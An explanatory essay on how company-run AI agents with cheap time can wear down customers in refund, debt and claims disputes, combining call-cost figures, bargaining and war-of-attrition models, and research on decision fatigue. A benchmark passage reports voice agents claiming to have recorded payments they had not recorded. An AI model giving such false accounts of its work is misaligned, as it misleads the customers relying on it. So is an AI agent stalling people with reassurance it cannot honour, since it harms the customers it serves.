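# How tireless AI agents can exploit human fatigue and time costs

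## AI agents that do not tire, and where people deal with them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that holds a conversation or carries out a task for a person or company with little supervision. Companies now use such agents to answer customers' calls, sell things, chase debts and handle claims. Suppose a company owes a woman $120 for a cancelled booking, and its AI agent answers her call. The agent asks for her booking number, then for a receipt she has already sent, then offers a voucher instead. It can go on like this all evening for a few dollars, but she has to be up at six. If she hangs up and never calls back, the company keeps the $120 it owes her.

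That outcome is attrition. The company wins because she gives up, not because it has persuaded her or has the better case. Her time cost is what the hours she spends on the dispute are worth to her. If she values an hour at $30, four hours of calls are worth as much as the whole refund. Hassle cost is broader and includes all the time, effort and annoyance of pursuing the claim, such as hunting for the receipt. Sludge is friction in the company's process that makes it harder for her to get what she wants or is owed, such as a phone menu with no option for refunds.

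Real cases tend to be messier, and customers can be worn down without anyone planning it. Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, describes how one of its writers sought an airline refund after a cancelled flight. The writer called at 9 p.m., heard that the wait would be more than two hours, and gave up. The next day the airline's AI phone agent failed three times to process the words "request refund" and hung up. The refund arrived after two online chat sessions, and the whole process took about an hour. The AI agent was broken rather than tireless, but a less stubborn customer might have stopped when it hung up.

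Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such annoyances cost American families at least $165 billion a year. That total also includes costs such as surprise fees and spam calls, so it does not measure how much money people lose by abandoning valid claims.

### How a voice agent works

A voice agent is an AI agent that speaks and listens over the telephone. When the company places the call, it uses a dialler, a program that works through a list of numbers. Diallers built for human staff limit how fast they place calls. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells to call centres slows down when fewer employees are likely to be free. AWS's *Connect Customer Outbound Campaigns adds abandonment rate pacing controls* (2026) describes a further limit, under which the dialler places only one call per available employee once too many people have answered and found nobody on the line.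 AWS illustrates this setting with a debt collection team. AI agents mostly remove the staff shortage that makes these limits necessary, because the company can run more copies of the software.

Next, the system has to work out who or what has answered. For *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) sampled 1,000 outbound calls made by the voice agents of their employer, Observe.AI. A live person answered 48.1% of them, voicemail 44.6%, another AI system 6.9%, and a recorded menu or announcement 0.4%. Their detector takes up to 20 seconds and assumes a human unless it finds evidence of a machine. It mislabelled 7 of the 241 live people in the half of the sample used for testing. Older detectors are meant to keep employees from wasting time on answering machines. For an AI caller, Kumar and colleagues write, "Talk time is cheap", and hanging up on a person is one of the serious mistakes.

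Once a person is talking, the commonest design runs three programs in a chain, which Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, call a cascade:

1. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text.
2. A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, reads the text and decides what to say or do.
3. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound.

*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes such a cascade for a bank. It connects a rented phone service to customer accounts and can hand the call to an employee. Newer systems use a single model to hear and speak. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announces one that can listen while it talks and passes harder reasoning to a second model in the background.

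None of these models comes with information about the caller's account. The company supplies written rules and a set of tools, small programs that the model can run to look up a bill or take a payment. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, likewise leaves permissions and business records under the control of the company's own application. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a test built around an electricity company's billing line. The agent has sixteen tools, including one that transfers the call to a human. The tools that give access to an account stay locked until the caller has given an account number, a name and one more detail, such as a postal code.

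None of the sixteen tools issues a refund. An agent with only those tools could politely discuss the woman's $120 for an hour and still be unable to pay it, so her best hope would be the transfer.

### What an hour costs

The median US customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Wages made up 70.0% of private employers' labour costs in June 2026, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). If that average holds for call centres, an employer pays about $31 for an hour of a representative's work.

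A voice agent costs roughly a tenth of that. Under AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer Pricing*, a call costs 3.8 cents a minute with AI features included, and an incoming US phone line adds 0.22 cents a minute, for a total of about $2.40 an hour. Calls that the company places in bulk cost just under $3 an hour. In OpenAI's worked example for developers, a 90-second conversation costs 9.5 cents, including 2 cents for the model in the background, or $3.80 an hour before phone charges.

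AWS charges the same 3.8 cents a minute whether the customer is waiting in a queue, talking to an AI agent or talking to an employee, whose pay is extra. So keeping customers on hold was cheap long before AI agents arrived (ten minutes costs about 40 cents), and now talking to them is cheap too.

An hour of AI does not buy the same work as an hour of a trained employee, though. Meyer and colleagues tested fourteen voice systems on 100 billing tasks. The average call cost between 5 and 63 cents, excluding telephone and hosting charges, but the best system completed only 44.7% of its calls. The researchers deliberately chose hard tasks and used another AI as the customer, so real completion rates could be much higher. More important for attrition, 54.2% of the calls that the simulated customer considered successful had in fact failed. For instance, an agent would say it had recorded a payment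 when it had not recorded the right amount. A real customer would find out weeks later and have to start again.

The price of AI agents could also rise. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer service case, which is more than many human agents working offshore cost. The forecast is for cost per case, not per hour. If it comes true, some companies will save nothing by replacing staff, and losing an evening will be as much of a burden to the customer as it is now.

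*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, applies the general point to bargaining. Standard models assume that both sides are impatient because delay uses up their time. An AI agent's running cost is computing, which is getting cheaper, so it can start negotiating earlier and hold out longer. The paper does not test this theoretical argument on real negotiations, but the prices above fit it well enough.

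Pressure and stress, as well as cost, can limit how long human staff stay on a call. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that representatives may be under pressure to answer a set number of calls, and that dealing with dissatisfied customers can be stressful. These conditions give an employee reasons to end a long call, and one way to do so is to give the customer what she wants. An AI agent has no such reason unless the company builds one in.

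### Delay, repeat contact and long conversations

A company can use an AI agent's time, which costs it little, to delay, to contact someone repeatedly, or to prolong a conversation.

Delay is typical of customer service, where the company already has the money and the customer wants it back. Companies can delay customers without AI. According to Groundwork Collaborative, US regulators alleged that Comerica Bank had a policy called "Heavy Queue", under which it deliberately dropped calls before customers could reach a representative. An AI agent can make delay less obvious by filling the wait with questions and reassurance, so the customer may take longer to notice that nothing is happening.

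In debt collection, by contrast, the company wants money that the other person has, so it gains by calling repeatedly. Some collectors already use AI agents to make these calls. At AWS's prices, a one-minute call to each of a thousand people costs about $50. A thousand minutes of an employee's time would cost about $500, not counting time lost between calls.

Companies prolong conversations mostly when they are trying to sell something or keep a customer from cancelling. A judge found that the radio company SiriusXM made customers talk to a live employee and sit through as many as five offers before they could cancel, according to Groundwork Collaborative. Each offer took paid staff time, whereas a sixth or tenth offer from an AI agent would add a few cents to the company's costs.

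Formal disputes, such as insurance claims, appeals and lawsuits, involve both delays and repeated contact, and much of the burden is paperwork. Groundwork Collaborative gives the example of the health insurer Cigna, whose members must print and post a claim form with itemised receipts to recover the cost of care outside its network. Software that can read each submission and ask for one more document would let an insurer keep this sort of exchange going with very little effort, and a patient with her own agent could keep it going with little effort too.

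### Two reasons for giving in

The woman with the $120 claim may be making a sensible judgement when she gives up. She has learned that the refund will take at least two more evenings, and she would rather have the evenings. She would decide the same way after a good night's sleep, and a friend who knew the facts would tell her to drop it. If anything is wrong here, it is how much time the company makes people spend on a claim.

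Or tiredness may have impaired her judgement. Fifty minutes into the call, she accepts a $40 voucher that she would have refused at the start, and the next morning she can't think why. The voucher was no better an offer by then, and accepting it was a mistake that the length of the call helped to cause.

Giving up from fatigue looks the same from the outside as giving up to save time, so a person who gives up after a long call may not be exhausted. The airline customer who gave up at 9 p.m. faced a two-hour queue that would have lasted past eleven, so hanging up was reasonable. Calling again the next day suggests that the customer still thought the claim was worth pursuing. Tiredness may also have played a part, but we can't tell from the story alone.

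Better evidence would have to separate time costs from fatigue. If time costs make people quit, more people should persist for $500 than for $50, and more should quit as the remaining steps get longer. The hour already spent should not matter, since nobody can get it back. To show fatigue, a researcher would need to make the same offer to comparable people, some rested and some tired, with the same amount of time left, and find that the tired ones chose worse. Observing only that people quit after an hour on the phone shows neither, because by then they have also learned how slow the company is.

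The remedies differ for the same reason. Someone who can't spare the time needs a shorter process, or payment for the hours the company wasted. Offering her a break is useless and may make things worse, because it spreads the claim over another day. A tired person does need a break, along with the right to undo in the morning what she agreed to at night. Shortening the call helps both of them, so it is a good place to start when nobody knows which problem someone has.

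### The same trait in the customer's favour

An agent that does not tire can also answer questions at three in the morning, or explain a bill repeatedly to someone who is embarrassed to keep asking a person. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes an agent that books medical appointments at any hour and without a queue. It reports a cost of about 3 cents a booking, compared with 75 cents for a receptionist, who can handle about 20 calls an hour. The 3 cents exclude speech and telephone charges, so a voice version would cost more. For a patient who works during office hours, being able to book at midnight probably matters more than the saving in money.

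Customers can have agents too. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027, which few people would have the patience to do. Phone assistants, a modest version of this, already answer calls from unknown numbers, ask who is calling and decide whether to put the call through. They are the main reason an AI system picked up 69 of the 1,000 calls Kumar and colleagues examined.

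## Why the side with cheaper time tends to win

Suppose the woman with the $120 claim has no AI agent and has to decide whether to call the company again. The simplest rule is to keep calling as long as the value of the claim, multiplied by the chance that the next call succeeds, is more than the cost of making that call.

Suppose a customer is seeking a $120 refund and her time is worth $30 an hour, so a 40-minute call costs her $20. If she has a 30% chance of getting the refund, the call is worth $36 on average and she should make it. If the chance is 15%, the call is worth $18 and she should drop the claim. She breaks even at 20/120, or about 17%.

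Each failed call lowers her estimate of the chance that the next one will work. Say she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company never pays and a 50% chance that it pays on 60% of calls. Her first call then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, she has more reason to think the company never pays, and her estimate for the next call falls to 17%, which only just justifies the $20. After a second failure it falls to 8%, and she should stop. By then she has lost $40 worth of time, although each call was a reasonable bet when she made it.

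The company can do the same calculation. With an AI agent at about $3 an hour, a 40-minute call costs it $2, and it keeps $120 if she gives up. The call pays for itself if it makes her 1.7 percentage points more likely to give up. With an employee at $31 an hour, it would have to make her about 17 points more likely to. The company can also change the numbers in her calculation, for instance by sending every caller first to someone with no authority to pay, as in a model of tiered complaint handling by the economists Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu.

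This rule assumes the company has a fixed chance of paying. In a real dispute, the company's willingness to pay depends on how long it expects her to hold out, and she will hold out longer if she expects it to pay soon. Modelling both expectations together requires game theory.

### Bargaining over a split

The standard starting point is Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and so on until they agree.

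Delay hurts both of them, and a number between 0 and 1 measures each side's patience: the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. Call it d1 for the player who moves first and d2 for the other. Let v1 be the share that the first player gets when proposing, and v2 the share that the second gets when proposing. The first player has to leave the second at least what refusing would bring, which is v2 one round later, or d2 × v2. That gives two equations, which Roldán (2017), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, sets out in slides on the later literature:

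- v1 = 1 − d2 × v2
- v2 = 1 − d1 × v1

Putting the second into the first gives v1 = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1 × d2).

If the AI agent has a patience of 0.99 and the woman has 0.90, the agent gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%, when it proposes first. When she proposes first, she gets 0.01/0.109, or about 9%, and the agent gets the other 91%. Out of $120, she ends up with about $10 or $11. She loses most of the refund because the agent is more patient, and going first gains her only about a dollar.

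Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum, which is closer to a phone call. If the player with the lower cost moves first, that player takes the whole pie. If each round costs the woman $20 and the agent $2, and she moves first, she can keep only $2, because that is what the agent would lose by rejecting her offer and waiting a round. The result would be just as lopsided if the costs were $2.10 and $2.00, which is hard to believe. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, similarly object that in Rubinstein's theory slight impatience between offers "completely determines the outcome".

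There are two other reasons not to rely on the 92%. Rubinstein's players agree on the first offer, so they lose no time to bargaining. And neither player gets any of the pie until they agree, whereas a company that owes a refund already has the money. Her refusal to settle hurts the company less than the model assumes, so her real position is probably worse. The model suits haggling over a new purchase better than a refund.

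### Waiting for the other side to quit

In many refund disputes, the company either pays or doesn't, so there is no split to bargain over and each side hopes the other will tire first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Both sides use up time or other resources for as long as they stay in, and the first to quit loses the prize.

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the war of attrition model in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain displays in which animals face each other without fighting and the one that keeps going longer wins. The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, such as a good territory rather than a poorer one. He showed that no fixed staying time can be stable, because a rival who stays slightly longer would always win. Staying times have to be random, distributed so that a contest that has lasted an hour can be expected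 to continue for as long as a new one. On average, the two contestants together use up as much as the prize is worth. He thought the model agreed rather well with a study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

His animals all had the same costs. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) covers the general case, in which the two sides can differ. The central quantity is the concession rate, the chance per unit of time that a side still holding out gives in.

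Take the next six minutes of the woman's dispute. Staying in costs her $3. If the company were more than 2.5% likely to give in during those minutes, staying would be worth more than $3 and she would certainly stay. If it were less likely, she would quit now. For her to be in two minds, which is what random quitting requires, the chance has to be 2.5%, or a rate of 0.25 an hour. The general formula is:

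concession rate of one side = the other side's hourly cost ÷ the other side's prize

The company's quitting rate is 30/120 = 0.25 an hour, while the woman's is only 3/120 = 0.025, because the company's time costs so little that a tiny chance of her quitting is enough to keep it from quitting.

So the company, whose time costs less, gives in at ten times her rate. If the other side never gave in, the company would last four hours on average and she would last forty. She wins 0.25/0.275, or 91%, of these contests. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12* of a game theory course at MIT, calls this prediction "paradoxical", and Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium behind it "quirky".

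The algebra is right, but it describes only one of several ways the contest could go. If she expects the company to hold out forever, she should quit at once, and if the company expects her to quit at once, it should hold out. Those choices are consistent with each other, and so are the reverse, in which she holds out and the company quits at once. Hendricks and colleagues found a range of such equilibria. As long as each side is sure that the other will eventually give in if doing so is in its interest, how much each loses by waiting isn't enough to determine who wins.

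### A small chance of never giving in

Doubt about whether the other side will ever yield determines the winner. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989) showed in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* that when players might be irrationally stubborn, there can be a single equilibrium, in which the weaker side, for example the more impatient one, concedes immediately. Abreu and Gul built this into a full theory of bargaining in which each player may be an obstinate type who never accepts less than a fixed demand. Their players lose from delay because they discount the future, while the version below follows Wolitzky's lecture and uses hourly costs instead.

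Give each side a 1% chance of being stubborn, and keep the prizes at $120 and the costs at $30 and $3 an hour.

1. The concession rates stay at 0.25 an hour for the company and 0.025 for the woman. Each side cares only about the overall chance that the other gives in, whatever mixture of stubborn and ordinary opponents lies behind it.
2. Only ordinary players give in, so every hour without a concession makes stubbornness look more likely. The probability grows exponentially at the concession rate. Starting from 1%, the company's reaches certainty after ln(100)/0.25 = 4.605/0.25 = 18.4 hours. Hers takes 4.605/0.025 = 184 hours.
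3. Both have to reach certainty at the same moment. If the company got there first, an ordinary customer would quit on the spot. The company would see that coming and stop giving in shortly beforehand, which breaks the rates in step 1.
4. She is far behind, so she can catch up only by giving in at the very start so often that holding out becomes strong evidence of stubbornness. Let q be the chance that she does not give in at once. If she holds out, the probability that she is stubborn jumps from 0.01 to 0.01/q. Over 18.4 hours it then grows by a factor of e^(0.025 × 18.4), or 1.585. It has to end at 1, so q = 0.01 × 1.585 = 0.016.

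She therefore gives in at once about 98% of the time, so the side with cheaper time now nearly always wins. It wins for the same reason it lost before, which is that an ordinary company would give in quickly. A company that hasn't given in after a few hours therefore looks stubborn, while a customer who has held out that long has given almost no evidence of being stubborn, because an ordinary customer would take days to give in.

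Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, give a general formula for the immediate concession. With the numbers in this example, her chance of giving in at once is 1 − z × y^(−0.1), where z is the chance that she is stubborn, y is the chance that the company is, and 0.1 is her concession rate divided by the company's. Some other starting points:

| Chance the company never yields | Chance she never yields | How often she gives in at once |
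|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| One in a million | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 63% | Never |

The company needs hardly any reputation for stubbornness compared with the huge one she needs. If both sides had equal costs and a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither would give in at once, so the company's advantage comes from its lower costs.

Having more time than the company thinks may not even help a customer. In Myatt's model, each side knows its own ratio of prize to cost but only the likely range of the other's. When the chance of endless fighting is very small, the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at once, even if it is actually stronger. A retired customer with free evenings could give up because the company thinks she is busy and would wait her out. Myatt notes that with a larger chance of endless fighting, the side that looks weaker quits quickly rather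 than instantly, and that evenly matched sides do fight. If something like this happens in practice, call records will miss much of it, because a customer who gives up at once never calls.

### Why a refusal by software is believable

All of this depends on the woman believing that the company might never pay, and an announcement alone won't convince her. Maynard Smith made the point about animals that if contestants could win by declaring how long they would last, they would all say forever. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fanning and Wolitzky quote, described bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". Most such commitments are hard to establish with human staff, because customers know that an employee who says a refund is impossible may have a supervisor, some discretion and a queue of other callers.

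A company can build a software agent that is unable to give in. The electricity company's test agent, for instance, had no tool for issuing a refund. The people who could add one are not on the call, so the customer cannot wear them down. The software also applies the same rule to every caller, so people who compare their experiences online can learn that the agent will not give in.

Cheaper time also makes the company's threat to hold out more believable. Holding out for 18.4 hours costs about $55 with an AI agent and about $570 with an employee, and few customers would believe that a company would spend $570 to keep $120.

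Transfers to a human weaken this kind of commitment. If customers learn that the agent transfers anyone who keeps asking to an employee who can pay, they know that its refusal is only a delay. The commitment also works only on people who know about it. An agent that says it is looking into a refund it can't pay will keep some customers on the line who would otherwise have quit, which wastes their time and a little of the company's money.

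### How far to trust the 98%

The 98% figure is a result of the model, not a forecast, because customers don't do these calculations before they call and real disputes are messier. Wolitzky summarizes the field evidence as showing that strikes end in compromise more often than war-of-attrition models predict, and that one side rarely concedes completely. Bargaining on eBay also produces more split-the-difference offers and more permanent disagreement than the theory allows for.

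Laboratory tests give some support to the idea of stubborn types. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014) had people bargain under Abreu and Gul's rules. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, subjects who knew they might face a computer that never moved from a fixed demand made that demand more often themselves. So people see the advantage of being mistaken for a machine that won't concede. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts.

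The effect of reputation is harder to predict, because the example has only one customer and a company deals with thousands. Giving in to her might encourage others, so the company has more than $120 at stake. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, model a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. The long-lived player repeatedly accepts a wasteful outside settlement, such as one a court might impose, to build a reputation until later opponents give way. A company can likewise fight over one refund to build a reputation that makes later customers give way.

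A reputation shared across disputes can also hurt the player who holds it. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who bargains with two opponents at once, where everyone sees every concession. Yielding to one opponent reveals to the other that the central player can yield. The central player never does better than it would if the two disputes were separate, and it does worse when its initial reputation for stubbornness lies between those of its opponents. The weaker opponent can gain. This would apply to a company facing a determined consumer group and an ordinary customer over the same fee, if the settlements were public. Most refunds are private, though, so companies can usually pay the customer who complains most without the others finding out.

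Competition sometimes helps. If refusing the $120 would lose the company a customer worth $150 in future profit, it gains nothing by refusing. But a rival can't refund a booking she has already paid for, and people choosing an airline or a hotel rarely know how it treats claims. Being able to switch easily can also make delay worse, as in a model by Atakan and Ekmekci that Fanning and Wolitzky describe. Firms and workers in the model can leave one negotiation and quickly find another partner. This removes the early concessions that would otherwise have settled matters, so the market wastes more on delay.

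An outside option protects her better when it applies to the claim itself, as a dispute through her card issuer might. Compte and Jehiel, whose work Fanning and Wolitzky also review, considered players who would rather leave than accept a stubborn opponent's terms. Looking stubborn then only drives the other side away, so neither side tries it, and they settle at once on the split that Rubinstein's model predicts. The agent then loses the advantage of stubbornness but keeps the advantage of patience, which gave it over 90% in the earlier example. To get more than about $10, she needs an alternative worth more than that. If the card dispute is worth $70 to her after the hassle, she can turn down anything less. However, in an experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, outside options made subjects less likely to copy a computer's aggressive demands, but subjects took those options too often and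 bargaining became no more efficient.

Many people would be angry enough to fight for $120 on principle, and an economist would count them as stubborn types. In an early experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide the chance of winning a prize worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Agreements clustered around two splits that someone could call fair, which were an equal chance each and a 75% chance for the player with the smaller prize. Some pairs never agreed. When a company plainly owes a refund, the fair answer is even more obvious, so the share of customers who won't give in may be well above 1%. The table suggests that even 10% would not be enough to protect the other customers. In the model, a stubborn customer waits about four hours on average for an ordinary company to pay, which at $30 an hour costs her as much as she wins, though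 she may still think it was worth it.

An AI agent's advantage in waiting depends on the possibility that it will never yield, and this is the assumption companies can change most easily. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Roger Myerson in which one player might be stubborn and the other certainly isn't. If both are patient, the possibly stubborn player gets close to the full demand, however much delay hurts each side. So if the agent will certainly settle and the customer might not, the agent's ability to wait no longer helps it, and the customer should get nearly everything she is owed.

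"Certainly" is a strict condition, however. With the costs in the example and a 1% chance that the woman is stubborn, the chance that the company never yields would have to be below one in a hundred billion billion before the advantage passed to her. Nobody holds beliefs that precise, which is a good reason not to take the model literally. Still, the model suggests that a friendly agent with a vague promise to help won't change much. A published rule that the agent pays every refund for a cancelled booking within a week, with no discretion to refuse, would come much closer to meeting the condition.

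## What fatigue does to human decisions

The models so far apply even if the woman with the $120 claim doesn't get tired. But a long call might also impair her judgement. Psychologists call a version of this idea decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions makes later decisions worse. The evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The approval rate fell from about 65% at the start of a session to close to zero by the end, then returned to about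 65% after the break.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have already made many decisions take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did take less work. They averaged 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

This explanation works only if the cases heard late in a session were as strong as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judge chose when to break without knowing what the next case was. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, disagreed in a reply the same year. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) recounts that they learned prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, and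 such prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger's team then added legal representation to the analysis and still found a decline, but did not report whether it was as large as before.

Glöckner's own objection applies even if the cases were heard in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires and who ends a session when the next case would overrun the time left. Approvals take longer than refusals, so most cases that still fit near the end are refusals. With five minutes left, only 12% of approvals would fit, compared with 46% of refusals. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the approval rate there. The simulated approval rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

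The simulated judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. When Glöckner removed this foresight, a drop of only about 15% remained. That drop came from two features he had copied from the original data: the researchers had left out the last 5% of cases in each session, and successive rulings tended to resemble each other. The simulation shows that planning could have produced the pattern, but we don't know whether the real judges planned this way.

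The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Psychologists often measure differences in standard deviations (d) and usually call a d of 0.8 large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found a smaller fall in 804 newer rulings from the same setting, with approvals dropping from 60% to around 30% over a session. Each later place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of approval by 1.38 percentage points. Prisoners who appeared late were less likely to have a lawyer, but this did not explain the decline, and the researchers found little sign that judges were planning their sessions as Glöckner supposed. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, but the two papers describe the ordering of cases differently. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service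 set the order at random, whereas according to the 2011 paper it depended on when the lawyers arrived. Judges' decisions probably do change over a session, but Meier's team list hunger and bad mood alongside fatigue as possible causes.

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a much larger American study, found a smaller effect. It examined 96,318 arraignments, hearings soon after an arrest at which a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the next court date. The 41 judges worked eight-hour shifts with one meal break. After adjustment for criminal record, charge and many other factors, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. in the day shift, and by about as much between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. in the evening shift. They did not recover right after the meal break, and they stayed flat for the rest of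 the shift. This counts against the fatigue explanation, since an hour or more of food and rest should restore a tired judge. Judges also did not side with the prosecutor more often as the hours passed, although that would be an obvious shortcut.

### Ego depletion in the laboratory

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which treats self-control as a limited supply that effort uses up. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual test. Some participants start with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while others do an easy version. Everyone then does a second task that also demands self-control. If the theory is right, people who started with the hard version should do worse on the second task.

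For years, published studies appeared to support the effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own meta-analysis of these studies found an effect size of d = 0.62. Another team corrected for the fact that small studies tend to be published only when they succeed, and the effect shrank to almost nothing. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a preregistered test with 2,142 participants in 23 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

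Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the tiring task was too mild. In the original version, participants got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist it under complicated new rules. The replication kept the rules but left out the habit-forming stage. The objection is fair, but later tests also found little or no depletion. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found none in data from another large project, Many Labs 3. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published a further preregistered test across 36 laboratories, which found an effect size of d = 0.06. Englert and Bertrams still regard the question as open.

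These first tasks usually take minutes, so the failures are strong evidence against a quick drain on willpower but much weaker evidence about how a whole evening of phone calls affects someone.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

The best test on people at work is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), which studied nurses who answer calls to Sweden's medical advice line, 1177. On each call, the nurse rates how urgently the person needs to be seen, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse takes about 21 calls with little time between them.

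The researchers explored 203,100 older judgements to design the study. They then fixed their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis, and the journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. This order matters because a tired person might ask fewer questions or take longer over each one, so a researcher who sees the data first can interpret almost any pattern as fatigue.

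Their reasoning was that a tired nurse finds it harder to gather and weigh information, so she gathers less and relies more on what she already expects. They derived two predictions:

- Tired nurses will choose their personal default more often, meaning the rating that the nurse most often gives for that type of complaint, such as chest pain.
- Tired nurses will give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor sooner is safe and saves further questions.

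To test the predictions, the researchers compared tired and fresh nurses using 9,648 calls from weekday afternoons. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap then, and both groups take calls from the same queue in practically random order, so they handle the same kinds of call. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for 0.6 hours and had handled about four.

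The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. They used only busy stretches, with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls.

The table's last column gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if fatigue has no effect than if the prediction is right. The researchers had set 10 as the threshold for conclusive evidence.

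| Comparison | Prediction | Difference when tired (95% range) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | More defaults | Odds 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Higher urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10 higher) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | More defaults | Odds 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 26 |
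| Before a break against after | Higher urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) | 48 |

The differences around breaks are even the opposite of what decision fatigue predicts. Andersson and colleagues write that they "looked long and hard for decision fatigue but couldn't find it".

The Bayes factors probably overstate the evidence against fatigue, though. They depend on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis, and the stated analysis allowed for absurdly large ones, with a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 4. Such a wide assumption favours "no effect". A rough recalculation of the 22-to-1 result, treating effects of about 0.2 standard deviations as typical, gives about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way. The ranges are a safer guide, and they allow for a small effect after nearly a full day's work. An effect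 on urgency much above a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, is unlikely.

The same data show how easily time of day can produce a false result. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue, because the problems people call about change over the day, as does whether local clinics are open. Many earlier studies relied on time of day alone.

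Andersson and colleagues state several limits. They studied one organisation, tested one definition of decision fatigue, and did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. They inferred shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so some apparent breaks may have been paperwork. They also had no data on how the nurses used the software that guides them through a caller's symptoms. If the software helps tired nurses, people without such help might do worse. Because the new sample was smaller than planned, the test of defaults around breaks had slightly less statistical power than intended.

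### Studies that do find an effect

Plenty of studies report that decisions change over a working day. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, gathered 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. Three of the larger ones:

- **Financial analysts.** In 386,924 earnings forecasts, accuracy fell as an analyst issued more forecasts in a day, and analysts leaned more on what others had already predicted.
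- **Loan officers.** Among 26,501 credit applications, approvals fell towards the middle of the day and rose again later in the afternoon.
- **Doctors.** In 21,867 visits for respiratory infections, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than at the start.

Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples this large, but there are possible explanations other than fatigue. According to another study in the review, analysts deal with important firms earlier in the day. Later forecasts would then cover less important firms, and even an analyst who isn't tired might reasonably put less effort into them. Patients who come late in a session may also differ from those who come early.

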